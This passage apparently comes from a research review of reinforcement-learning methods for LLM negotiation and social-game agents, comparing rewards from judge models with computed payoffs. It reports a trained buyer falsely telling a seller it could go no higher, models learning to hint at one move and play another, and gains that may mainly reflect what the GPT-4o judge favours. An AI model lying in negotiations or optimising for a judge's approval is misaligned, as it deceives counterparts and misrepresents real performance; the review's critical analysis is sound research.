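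The rescaling formula subtracts the smallest reward and divides by the range, but it does not specify whether these come from one dialogue or the whole dataset. If they come from one dialogue, G cancels out:

(G·A − G·A_min) / (G·A_max − G·A_min) = (A − A_min) / (A_max − A_min).

The most helpful message would then earn 1 and the least helpful 0, whether the episode scored 8 or 2. The reward would still depend on the judge's opinion of each message, but not on how well the conversation went. When the range comes from the whole dataset, as in the example, the reward depends on both.

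GPT-4o is given the other character's response when it assigns the shares, but the reward model has to predict them without it. The reward model therefore learns how characters played by GPT-4o usually react, and its predictions may be wrong for sellers not played by GPT-4o.

Labelling messages with hindsight made a large difference. When GPT-4o labelled each message from the preceding dialogue alone, the trained model scored 6.69 on the hard scenarios, about the same as the imitation model's 6.76. With labels based on the full dialogue, it scored 7.81. Liang and colleagues likewise found that models gave better shopping advice when trained on feedback given after the outcome.

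Each share is still only a judgment of how much a message helped. Yu and colleagues asked four people to label the messages in 20 dialogues. Their labels had correlations of 0.64 to 0.77 with GPT-4o's and 0.72 to 0.93 with one another's. GPT-4o and the raters largely agreed on which messages seemed to help, but this does not test whether those messages did help.

### Goal scores and ablations

The main results use GPT-4o as both the conversation partner and the judge. In this comparison, Sotopia-RL scored highest on the 14 hard scenarios but not on the full set of 90. EPO in the table is an earlier training method applied to the same Qwen model.

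| Model | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 8.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.64 | 8.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with EPO | 6.81 | 8.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Sotopia-RL | 7.17 | 8.31 |

Sotopia-RL leads GPT-4o by 0.20 on the hard scenarios. It scored 7.39 in a separate comparison of conversation partners, for what appears to be the same pairing, so scores may shift by about 0.20 between evaluations. Another method, AMPO, scored 7.50, but it writes more than 640 tokens of reasoning and text per message. Yu and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because their model writes only the message.

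The researchers also varied the reward while keeping an imitation-trained partner. Scores were higher against this easier partner, and the complete method reached 7.81 on the hard scenarios and 8.57 on the full set.

| Reward used in training | Goal score, hard scenarios |
|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 6.76 |
| Whole goal score given to every message | 5.61 |
| Goal score divided into shares that add up to 1 | 6.74 |
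| Goal score with independent shares | 7.21 |
| Relationship score with independent shares | 7.24 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge averaged | 7.81 |
| The same three, with the goal counted twice | 7.05 |

Giving every message the same reward produced worse results than using no reinforcement learning, which supports assigning credit to individual messages. The case for combining several dimensions is less clear, because training on the relationship score alone raised the goal score as much as training on the goal score did. Good relations may help a character get what it wants, but a judge may also give a higher goal score to any conversation that ends pleasantly.

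Counting the goal twice lowered the goal score by 0.76, more than the extra dimensions had added. There is no obvious reason why more weight on the goal should make a model worse at achieving it. Chance differences between training runs could explain part of the drop, and repeating each run several times would show how much.

Another test raises doubts about the combined reward. The researchers had the imitation model write several candidates for each message and let a reward model choose among them. The combined reward model raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.85, while the one trained on shares that add up to 1 raised it to 7.20. The combined reward had produced the best trained model, but it was among the less useful rewards for picking good messages. One possible explanation is that GRPO pushed the model towards features that its original messages rarely had.

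Length may be one of those features. The average message grew from 37 words after imitation training to 52 with the goal reward and 77 with the combined reward. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model stays engaged and does not collapse into short stock replies. But if judges favour longer messages, some of the higher score may reflect length.

### The same judge in training and testing

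GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, labeled the messages and scored the final test. A model trained this way can raise its score by producing conversations that GPT-4o rates highly, without better achieving its character's goals. If training improves the real result by 0.1 points and the conversation's appeal to the judge adds another 0.5, the measured gain is 0.6. A second judge with the same preferences would give the same figure.

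Yu and colleagues point out that their model outscored GPT-4o, and argue that copying GPT-4o could at best have matched its score. This shows that the model did more than copy, but it doesn't show that the model played better, because of the two, only their model was trained to maximise GPT-4o's scores.

The researchers checked for such problems by changing the judge. Sotopia-RL achieved a higher goal score than imitation alone under all five judges, by 0.86 with Qwen2.5-72B, 0.92 with DeepSeek-V3, 1.05 with GPT-4o, 1.29 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.49 with GPT-4. The model therefore did not just learn GPT-4o's quirks, though this check would not detect biases that all five judges share. Different language models also agreed fairly closely on the message labels, with correlations above 0.7.

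Changing the conversation partner had a larger effect. The gain over imitation was 1.48 with GPT-4o, whose dialogues had supplied the training data, but 0.38 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, the average over all seven qualities fell slightly, from 3.35 to 3.24.

Human ratings are a more independent check. Four people from the research team rated 28 conversations for each method without knowing which method had produced each one.

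| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Combined reward | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People also rated Sotopia-RL above the earlier method, but by 0.48, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4o. The combined reward added 0.60 to GPT-4o's score but only 0.09 to the human score. People rated so few conversations that the 0.09 could easily be chance, and GPT-4o's scores match the benchmark averages, so they probably cover more conversations than people rated. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if the combined reward mainly improves what the GPT-4o judge favors.

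The human raters also read transcripts, so their scores are another form of approval. None of the reported measures is a price or another result that a rule could check. The closest is the judge's score for financial benefit, which runs from −5 to 5 and rose from 0.56 to 1.16 on the hard scenarios. The score for secret-keeping, which runs from −10 to 0, worsened from −0.09 to −0.61 on the full set. These secrets are facts about the characters rather than reservation prices, but a model that becomes more talkative could also reveal its reservation price when it bargains.

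### Labelling moves in Werewolf

In the deduction game Werewolf, the rules determine who wins. Nine players receive secret roles, and three of them are werewolves who know each other. Each night the werewolves choose a victim. Each day the players argue about who the werewolves are and vote someone out. Among the six villagers, the Seer can check one player's identity each night, the Witch has one healing potion and one poison, and the Guard can protect a player.

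A player can make good moves and lose because of teammates, so the final result is a poor label for any one move. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, label moves individually instead. They first trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate 17 experienced players, who had written down the reasons for their decisions. The imitation models then played with and against several other models, which produced about 12,000 moves labelled desirable and 8,000 labelled unacceptable. The labels came from three sources:

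- Rules covered night actions and votes. Poisoning a werewolf from the second day onwards is desirable, while poisoning a villager or abstaining from a vote is unacceptable.
- The other players' votes covered speeches. A werewolf's speech is desirable if the others do not vote the speaker out, and a Seer's speech is unacceptable if more than half of the villagers vote against the Seer.
- A judge model such as GPT-4o checked whether speeches contradicted the known facts of the game.

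Most of these labels depend on the true roles or on how other players reacted, rather than on how persuasive a speech looks to an outside reader. They can still reward luck. On the first night, the Seer knows nothing about the eight other players, so choosing whom to check is a guess with a 3 in 8 chance of finding a werewolf. The rules still label a successful check as desirable. Over many games, this adds noise but does not favour a particular strategy.

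KTO suits this kind of data because it doesn't require pairs of moves from the same position, and a game passes through each position only once, so there is usually no second move to compare. For each labelled move, the loss uses the change in the move's probability from the starting model to the current one, along with an estimate of the model's average drift. The loss for a desirable move falls as its probability rises by more than the average drift, and the loss for an unacceptable move falls as its probability drops. An S-shaped curve limits the influence of moves whose probabilities have already shifted a long way. Desirable moves have a weight of 0.7 and unacceptable ones a weight of 1, which gives the two groups nearly equal total weight despite their different sizes.

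The larger trained model, with 72 billion parameters, won an average of 61 per cent of its games in a tournament of seven models, counting games against itself as 50 per cent. It is more useful to compare it with the imitation model it started from. Against the five opponents that both faced, the imitation model won 58 per cent of games and the version with KTO won about 64 per cent. The KTO version also won 58 of 100 games against the imitation model. The improvement is probably real but not large, and several of the opponents had also taken part in the training games.

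Ye and colleagues also tested the model against 14 people who had each played more than a thousand games. The model controlled one whole team and won 12 of 20 games, 7 of them as the werewolves. An evenly matched team would win at least 12 about a quarter of the time, so the result suggests that the model can compete with experienced players, but it doesn't show that the model is better. In another 30 games with people and models on the same teams, the model won 62 per cent, while people averaged 54 per cent.

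People guessing which players were AI were right about the KTO-trained model 48.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for GPT-4o. They were right about the imitation model, before KTO, only 53.0 per cent of the time, so most of the human-like style came from imitation.

Tests with a 14-billion-parameter version help explain the gains in play. The imitation model, which had no further training, won 50 per cent of its games on average. Further training with move-by-move labels raised this to 55 per cent. When the researchers instead labelled every move in a winning game desirable and every move in a losing game unacceptable, it fell to 46 per cent.

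The choice of training opponents also mattered. A version trained only on games against copies of the imitation model beat that model 62 per cent of the time, but won 44 per cent of games against GPT-4o and 29 per cent against an agent that combined a language model with a separately trained game policy. This fits the theoretical result of Zhang, Wang and colleagues that the data must cover the ways an opponent can depart from expected play, since games against copies of a single model leave out many of them.

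Performance also carried over only partly to a variant in which a Hunter replaces the Guard. The KTO data included no games with a Hunter, although 134 of the annotated games used for imitation had one. In this variant, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3 per cent and GPT-4o 56.0 per cent, but GPT-4o won 54 per cent of the games between them. The imitation model averaged 50.7 per cent.

### Replaying a conversation from one message

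A more direct way to measure a message's contribution is to try several alternatives and compare how the conversations end. In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) do this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They stop a conversation at one of the model's turns and make eight copies. The model writes a different message in each copy, and each conversation then continues to the end of the game. The final reward in each copy is credited only to the message written at the branching point.

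GRPO treats the eight messages as one group, while DPO turns each pair of branches with different rewards into a preference pair. In the bicycle sale, three branches that ended with gains of 7, 4 and 0 for the buyer would give three pairs. Since each message is played out only once, a reckless offer can be the preferred one in a pair because the seller happened to concede. A third method, STaR, keeps the complete conversations with the highest rewards and trains the model to imitate them.

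The reward is the game's payoff plus two other terms. The first is a leverage score, which is what the best move would earn on average given the opponent's current inclinations. The researchers estimate those inclinations by querying the opponent model for its probability of choosing each action. In rock-paper-scissors, with 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, every move earns 1 on average against an opponent who plays at random. If conversation leads the opponent to choose scissors 60 per cent of the time and rock and paper 20 per cent each, playing rock earns 1.4 on average. The second term is a small bonus given when a judge model rates the dialogue as natural.

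A preliminary test used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the model could not play paper. Training on the game's payoff alone raised its win rate from 17 to 42 per cent, and adding the leverage score raised it to 56 per cent. These models often wrote terse, unnatural messages. Adding the naturalness bonus improved the dialogue, with a win rate of 57 per cent. In this design, the judge influences how the model writes, while the game still determines most of the reward.

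Rewarding accurate predictions of the opponent was less successful. The predictions improved, but the model won only 21 per cent of games. Cosentino and colleagues found a similar problem in released models, which had correct information about the other side's priorities but did not use it to get better deals.

The main experiment used ordinary rock-paper-scissors and two economic games. In Bertrand competition, two sellers repeatedly set prices, and the one with the lower price takes the whole market. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a price.

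| Training | Rock-paper-scissors: wins | Bertrand: normalised earnings | Bargaining: share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 73% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 71% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| STaR | 51% | −0.05 | 0.34 |

DPO did best in the two economic games, and GRPO won slightly more often at rock-paper-scissors. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues suggest that DPO learns more because it compares messages directly, while STaR trains only on successful examples and may settle on the first pattern that works. In bargaining, the model trained with STaR got a smaller share of the surplus than the untrained model, although the researchers make the general claim that every trained model did substantially better.

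In bargaining, the untrained buyer made an average loss of 334, while the buyer trained with DPO made an average profit of 329. If walking away pays zero, the untrained buyer would have done better by never trading.

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues trained and tested their model against the same fixed 3-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether these gains extend to unseen opponents. The trained model also always spoke second, and it always played the buyer in bargaining. The researchers acknowledge the single opponent and the lack of tests with people as limitations.

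This matters most in rock-paper-scissors, where the trained models learned to hint at one move and play another, and the fixed opponent kept countering the hinted move. Against an opponent that ignored the conversation and chose at random, any strategy would win a third of the time. An opponent that noticed the pattern could do even better. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a weak opponent through conversation, but it doesn't measure how exploitable the trained model is.

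### Gains in results and gains in approval

The experiments differ in how much of their evidence comes from results and how much from somebody's approval.

| Work | Measured by results | Measured by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Points won or lost against the partner, in line with the requested style | Ten users' ratings of style |
| Yu and colleagues | None | Goal scores from judge models and four people |
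| Ye and colleagues | Win rates against models and people | Guesses about which players were AI |
| Conchello Vendrell and colleagues | Wins, earnings and surplus against one opponent | Naturalness of the dialogue |

The gains in results all came from rewards that already contained information about results, such as the final points, the true roles in Werewolf or the payoff of each branch. Sotopia-RL, the one method that relied on a judge's general impression of a conversation, has no result-based test. Such training could improve bargaining, or it could just as easily produce mainly conversations that judges enjoy. Having the Sotopia-RL model and its imitation-only version buy from the same sellers, with assigned price limits, would help show which is true, because the prices they pay would not depend on a judge's opinion of the dialogue.

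## Training on bargaining payoffs

The price a model pays can also serve as its reward in training. Computed payoffs like this one provide a comparison for rewards learned from raters and judge models. But someone still has to decide which results count and how to score a negotiation that ends without a deal.

### Early payoff training and its effect on language

Researchers trained negotiating agents on payoffs before large language models arrived. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built agents that bargained in English over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate human dialogues, then trained on the points they won. When the researchers updated both agents at once, the messages drifted away from human language, because the agents were adapting to each other and their points did not depend on readable English. The researchers therefore kept one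 agent fixed as a model of human speech.

He, Chen and colleagues responded to this problem in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) by splitting the agent into parts. One part chooses a coarse move, such as proposing a price of 50, and another turns the move into a sentence. Reinforcement learning changes only the choice of moves, so training for a better price cannot garble the wording. Bergemann and colleagues point out that this design limits the agent's range of expression. Large language models are fluent before they learn to bargain, and recent projects usually train one model to choose both the price and the words.

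### A buyer trained on price

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act as a buyer. At each turn, the buyer writes private reasoning, a message to the seller, and a formal action such as an offer or an acceptance. The seller is a copy of the same model that the researchers never updated. Software blocks any move that would make the seller sell below its cost, so the buyer cannot profit from such a mistake. The products came from Amazon price histories, with 802 used for training and 128 for testing.

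When the parties agree, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. If B = 50, C = 40 and P = 43, the reward is 7/10, or 0.7, which equals the buyer's surplus share. If B = 40 and C = 50, no price suits both sides. A deal at P = 50 then earns (40 − 50)/10, or −1. The bars around B − C keep the denominator positive, so that a loss produces a negative reward.

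A negotiation without a deal earns a reward of 0. A buyer that offers more than its budget, or breaks the required format, gets −1 and the negotiation ends. This separate penalty matters when the surplus is large. With a budget of 50 and a seller's cost of 10, a buyer that paid 53 would get a reward of only −0.075 under the formula alone.

The penalty for deals that should not happen is flat in practice, although Liu and colleagues describe the formula as a graded penalty. The seller never accepts less than its cost C, so when C is above the buyer's budget B, the formula gives −1 or less for any deal. The researchers then raise any reward below −1 to −1. With a budget of 40 and a cost of 50, deals at 50 and 60 therefore both earn the buyer −1. The buyer can still learn to walk away, because doing so earns 0.

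Training with GRPO passed through four phases:

1. Up to iteration 12, the buyer learned to open low. Before training, its first offer was usually close to its whole budget.
2. From iteration 12 to 20, its openings were so low that sellers refused them. Conversations dragged on and the deal rate reached its lowest point.
3. From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer raised its openings slightly and closed more deals.
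4. From iteration 30 to 60, its openings fell again, but the deal rate stayed near 90 per cent and conversations grew longer.

The average reward stalled in the second phase because more failed negotiations offset the gains from better prices. A buyer that reaches a deal in a third of its negotiations and gets 0.9 of the surplus each time averages 0.3, the same as a buyer that reaches a deal in three quarters of them and gets 0.4.

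One test product had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it went straight to $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and falsely told the seller that it could go no higher. The seller accepted $30, which was $26 below the buyer's budget. Nothing in the reward discourages such false claims.

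Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to growing skill at persuasion, but patience could produce the same curves. If this seller lowers its price whenever a buyer keeps refusing, a buyer gains by refusing for longer, whatever it writes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the trained buyer's sequence of offers and replace its messages with neutral ones. If the prices stayed the same, persuasion would have contributed little.

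### The trained buyer against other sellers

The table compares the trained buyer with its untrained version and two larger models. The first pair of columns shows results against the kind of seller the buyer trained with. The second pair shows results against GPT-5.4, which the buyer did not face in training.

| Buyer | Familiar seller: reward | Familiar seller: deal rate | GPT-5.4 seller: reward | GPT-5.4 seller: deal rate |
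|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.408 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | −0.274 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.182 | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 91.8% | 0.122 | 92.6% |

Training also reduced how often the buyer exceeded its budget, from 10.4 to 0.1 per cent of negotiations with the familiar seller. The larger models were not trained in this market, so their scores are little evidence of what they could learn. The two Qwen buyers started from the same weights, so comparing them is informative.

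Much of the gain from training remained when GPT-5.4 became the seller. The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half, but the untrained buyer also did worse, so the gap between them narrowed only from 0.75 to 0.68. The trained buyer lost more deals than the larger models did, but made up for this by getting better prices.

The trained buyer's reward and surplus share are both reported as 0.408, but the share counts only completed deals. If a quarter of the buyer's negotiations failed and earned nothing, the two figures should differ. If 0.408 is the share, the reward would be about 0.31, still well above the 0.182 for GPT-5.4.

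The researchers also told the seller to beg for a higher price, to insult the buyer, or to refuse nearly every offer. The trained buyer earned 0.695, 0.499 and 0.117 in these conditions, respectively, while the GPT-5.4 buyer earned 0.380, 0.126 and about zero. Pleading hardly affected the trained buyer, which is good evidence that it isn't simply agreeable. However, none of these sellers had learned to exploit the buyer. A seller that knew this buyer tends to open at a fraction of its budget could ignore the opening offer and wait for a higher one.

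### Firm and accommodating play in a tournament

Researchers can also learn which behaviour earns a high payoff without training, by having models bargain with each other. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in their bargaining simulator with five models from 2025. Every model played every other model and itself, both as buyer and as seller. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, for 15,000 negotiations in total. For 400 of the items, some price suited both sides.

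The results for four of the models in those cases were:

| Model | Buyer: surplus share | Buyer: deal rate | Seller: surplus share | Seller: deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

Sellers did better than buyers partly because the seller always named the first price. o3 got the largest share in both roles and also closed the most deals, so firm bargaining did not have to mean more failed deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, but as a buyer it conceded more slowly than any other.

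Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse as a buyer. In each round of the negotiations it closed, it gave up 67 per cent of the gain it had left, compared with 47 per cent for o3. It paid more and closed fewer deals. Bergemann and colleagues take this as a warning against agreeable defaults in competitive settings. But their measure of concession leaves out failed talks, so it cannot explain those failures. Flash also had the shortest negotiations as a buyer, so giving up early may explain the lost deals better than yielding on price.

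When o3 was the buyer and no deal made sense, GPT-4.1 sold below cost 11.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for each across all buyers. A seller that looks reliable on average can therefore be unreliable against a strong opponent, which is one reason to test trained models against more than one opponent.

### Holding out and closing the deal

In the same simulator, Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then used GRPO to train them against GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. After each stage, the researchers tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training.

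In each cell of this table, the first figure is for negotiations with GPT-4.1 and the second is for negotiations with o3-mini. A bad deal is one that a model accepted even though no price suited both sides.

| Model, role and measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer, surplus share | 22.4% / 11.2% | 40.8% / 36.1% | 20.4% / 11.6% |
| 14B seller, surplus share | 39.4% / 33.2% | Between 51% and 68% | 40.2% / 37.8% |
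| 14B seller, deal rate | 97.3% / 94.5% | 49.3% / 41.0% | 99.0% / 95.5% |
| 8B seller, bad deals | 4.0% / 4.0% | 0.5% / 0.25% | 4.0% / 6.5% |

Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, and most of them closed fewer deals as a result. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate, but the models no longer got the better terms. The 8B buyer was an exception in the first stage, when imitation improved its prices and also raised its deal rate by 12 to 16 percentage points, from a little over half. It may have been so weak before training that it still needed to learn how to negotiate at all.

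Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. The model can earn up to 1 for its share of the surplus, plus up to 1.5 for well-formed actions and consistent offers. The surplus part is 0 if the negotiation fails or if the model accepts a deal beyond its own limit. For example, a buyer with a limit of 40 should walk away from a seller with a limit of 50, because agreeing to 50 would cost the buyer 10, but the surplus part is 0 either way. A model that does not know the other side's limit can never be sure whether a good deal exists. If it always tries to close, it gains reward when a good deal exists and loses nothing otherwise.

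This explains why the bad deals came back, but it explains the lost surplus less convincingly. After imitation, the 8B buyer closed 69.8 per cent of the worthwhile negotiations with GPT-4.1 at a share of 40.8 per cent, for an average of 0.28 per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, its share was 20.4 per cent, which would average only 0.20 even if it closed every deal. The buyer therefore lost behaviour that earned more of the surplus reward. The points for format and consistency may have favoured the new behaviour, or the training may have been unstable.

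By the same calculation, the 14B seller averaged 0.38 per worthwhile negotiation with GPT-4.1 before training, at most 0.34 after imitation, and 0.40 after reinforcement learning. The average fell after imitation because half of the seller's negotiations failed. For this seller, giving up some surplus on each deal was a slight improvement, and its higher share after imitation was a sign that it bargained too firmly.

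Imitating DeepSeek-R1 got the models better terms against both test opponents, which were new to them at that stage. The 8B buyer's share more than tripled against o3-mini. Reinforcement learning produced little gain to carry over to a new opponent, and the 8B seller made more bad deals against o3-mini than against its training partner.

### One seller and several buyers

A seller with several interested buyers also has to choose whom to bargain with. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, had a seller bargain privately with each of three buyers. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it could not bargain at length with all of them. One buyer could pay 40 to 55 per cent of the list price, another 65 to 80 per cent, and a third 100 to 115 per cent, but the seller did not know which buyer was in which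 range.

The reward for a sale is

R = (P − C) / (L − C), up to a maximum of 1,

where P is the price, C the seller's cost and L the list price. A seller with a cost of 40 and a list price of 60 earns 0.5 for a sale at 50. No sale earns 0, and offering or accepting a price below cost earns −1. Using the list price in place of a buyer's limit means that the seller earns more by finding the buyer who can pay more.

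The trained seller began as the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that served as the buyer in the earlier experiment, but it learned in a different order. In the first 12 training steps, it stopped selling below cost, which it had done in about a quarter of negotiations. It then closed more deals, but at prices close to cost. Its prices rose only after step 30, when its sales also shifted towards the buyer with the highest limit.

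| Test | Seller | Reward | Deal rate | Sales that went to the highest-limit buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers, as in training | Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.580 | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| Three buyers, as in training | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 68.0% | 38.2% |
| Five buyers, changed market | Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.540 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Five buyers, changed market | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.400 | 95.1% | 46.5% |

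The best buyer was easier to identify in the training market than in a real market. Only one buyer could ever pay the list price, and the next could pay at most 80 per cent of it. A seller could repeat the list price to each buyer and see whose bids kept rising. In one published example, the trained seller kept asking for the full $34.99 while one buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted.

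The changed market had five buyers, who chose their own opening bids and had limits anywhere from 40 to 115 per cent of the list price. The buyer with the highest limit made the highest opening bid 63.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning contacted hardly more than one buyer per negotiation and still made 69.1 per cent of its sales to the best one. The trained seller's share was barely higher, at 70.7 per cent, and its remaining advantage came mostly from getting more for each sale.

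The buyers were all versions of one model, saved at iterations 50, 60 and 70 of a single training run, although Liu and colleagues call them a diverse group. The seller had also trained against the version from iteration 60. Its gain held in a different market, but has therefore hardly been tested against different opponents.

These buyers were saved versions of the buyer that Liu and colleagues had trained on price in the earlier study, so the example also hints at how that buyer fares against a seller trained against it. The buyer had averaged about 84 per cent of the surplus with its own training seller. In the sale at $32.50, the buyer's limit was $38.37 and the seller's cost was $18.75, so the buyer got 30 per cent. One sale under different rules proves little, and the researchers fixed the buyers' opening bids. Still, a good result against a fixed seller does not guarantee one against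 a seller that adapts.

### Model size and learning rate

A model with 30 billion parameters is expensive to run for every small purchase. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers. Each negotiation covered a contract with seven to ten terms, including several on which the two sides' interests could differ without directly conflicting. A formula scored the finished contract from 0, the worst possible for the seller, to 1, the best. Failing to agree earned −0.3, and there were small deductions for malformed messages and long negotiations.

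The sellers trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers tested them only against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, with 1,152 negotiations for each version of each seller. They also varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights.

| Parameters | Gain at the original rate | Gain at triple the rate | Final score at triple the rate |
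|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.023 | 0.089 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.623 |

Tripling the learning rate gave the 4.5-billion-parameter model the largest gain of all, although small models had appeared to learn little from payoffs at the original rate. A researcher who saw only the results at the original rate might have blamed the model's capacity instead of the training settings. Similarly, if a small model fails to improve when trained on a reward learned from raters' preferences, the reward or the learning rate may be at fault.

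The two smallest models have a different design from the two largest, and Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so the table cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of design and chance. The frontier models are also a weaker benchmark here than the final scores suggest, because the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.525 as a seller before this training, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra.

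The tests used only unfamiliar buyers, and most of the gains hold against them. But an average gain can be misleading. At ten times the original rate, the smallest model gained 0.050 overall, but it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. For the other versions of that model, the difference was between 0.03 and 0.08. Terra belongs to the same family as the training buyers, so the seller had probably learned habits that worked on GPT models in particular. The seller's writing had also deteriorated, with fragments of the computer-readable action appearing in its message to the buyer in 92 per cent of its turns. This is similar to the drift that Lewis and colleagues saw in 2017.

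The researchers write that "a programmatic reward is still a proxy." The program calculates the score correctly, but the score depends on which buyers take part in training.

The larger sellers learned to propose contract terms in their first message. At the tripled rate, the 31-billion-parameter model opened with at least one term in 99.7 per cent of negotiations, up from 26 per cent before training, and its openings covered 69 per cent of the terms on average. The seller would have scored 0.757 if buyers had accepted those openings unchanged, but the final deals scored 0.135 less. The seller started high and gave way, which looks similar to the low openings of Liu and colleagues' buyer. Tabacof and Joglekar did not test a simple scripted seller that makes one ambitious offer and waits, so it is unclear how much of the score requires conversational skill.

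A trained seller could bargain firmly and still be polite. When a buyer offered $40,000 for a car, the trained 12-billion-parameter seller thanked the buyer for agreeing to the premium interior and said it would accept the price if the deal also included a service plan and accessories. The reward did not measure politeness, so this courtesy probably came from the model's earlier training. The reward did not penalize curtness either, and the seller in the multi-buyer market sent curt messages such as "I cannot go below $34.99."

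### Training across different negotiations

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a skill learned in one kind of negotiation carries over to another. Their method, SocialRL, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six tasks. Two involve dividing items, two haggling over a price, one negotiating a job contract with five terms, and one agreeing on a meeting time. Each negotiation produces a single reward between 0 and 1, based only on its outcome.

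The researchers first trained a separate copy of the model for each task:

| Task | Before training | After training on that task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.491 | 0.559 |
| Haggling over Craigslist items | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.540 | 0.746 |
| Buying in a marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.985 |
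| Negotiating a job contract | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.588 | 0.590 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.673 | 0.702 |

The largest gains came in the two price negotiations. Buyers opened below their own target price 3 per cent of the time before training and 78 per cent of the time after it. A buyer that opens at or above its target has no room to raise its offer and still reach that target.

On Craigslist, the model could not learn to open low from payoffs alone. It so rarely tried a low opening before training that reinforcement learning had almost no successful examples to reward. Hua and colleagues therefore had the model imitate better negotiations before they trained it on payoffs. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to open low without this step, but it was a much larger model in a different market. When a model fails to learn from payoffs, it may never have tried the right move, in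 which case a better reward formula would not help.

Some of the skill carried over between similar tasks. Training on Craigslist items raised the marketplace score to 0.491 and achieved nearly half the gain that came from training in the marketplace itself. Training in the marketplace achieved about 70 per cent of the gain on Craigslist that came from training on Craigslist items. However, training on meetings lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167 and the score for job contracts from 0.479 to 0.311.

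The two price tasks differ in their rules and in how the other side behaves, so the transfer between them is some evidence that the gain survives a change of opponent, though indirect because several things changed at once. Hua and colleagues also combined the six skills in one model, which averaged 0.627 across the tasks, about the same as GPT-4.1. They tested it against three opponents in each task but pooled the scores. Separate scores would be more informative, given the uneven result that Tabacof and Joglekar found for one of their sellers.

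### The reward for ending without a deal

All of these researchers reward a better price, but they assign different values to a failed negotiation. The table covers the cases that matter most for learning when to walk away.

| Work | No deal | Deal beyond the model's own limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one seller | 0 | −1 |
| Liu and colleagues, several buyers | 0 | −1 |
| Bergemann and colleagues | 0 for surplus | 0 for surplus |
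| Tabacof and Joglekar | −0.3 | Does not arise, and the worst contract earns 0 |
| Hua and colleagues, marketplace | 0 | 0 |

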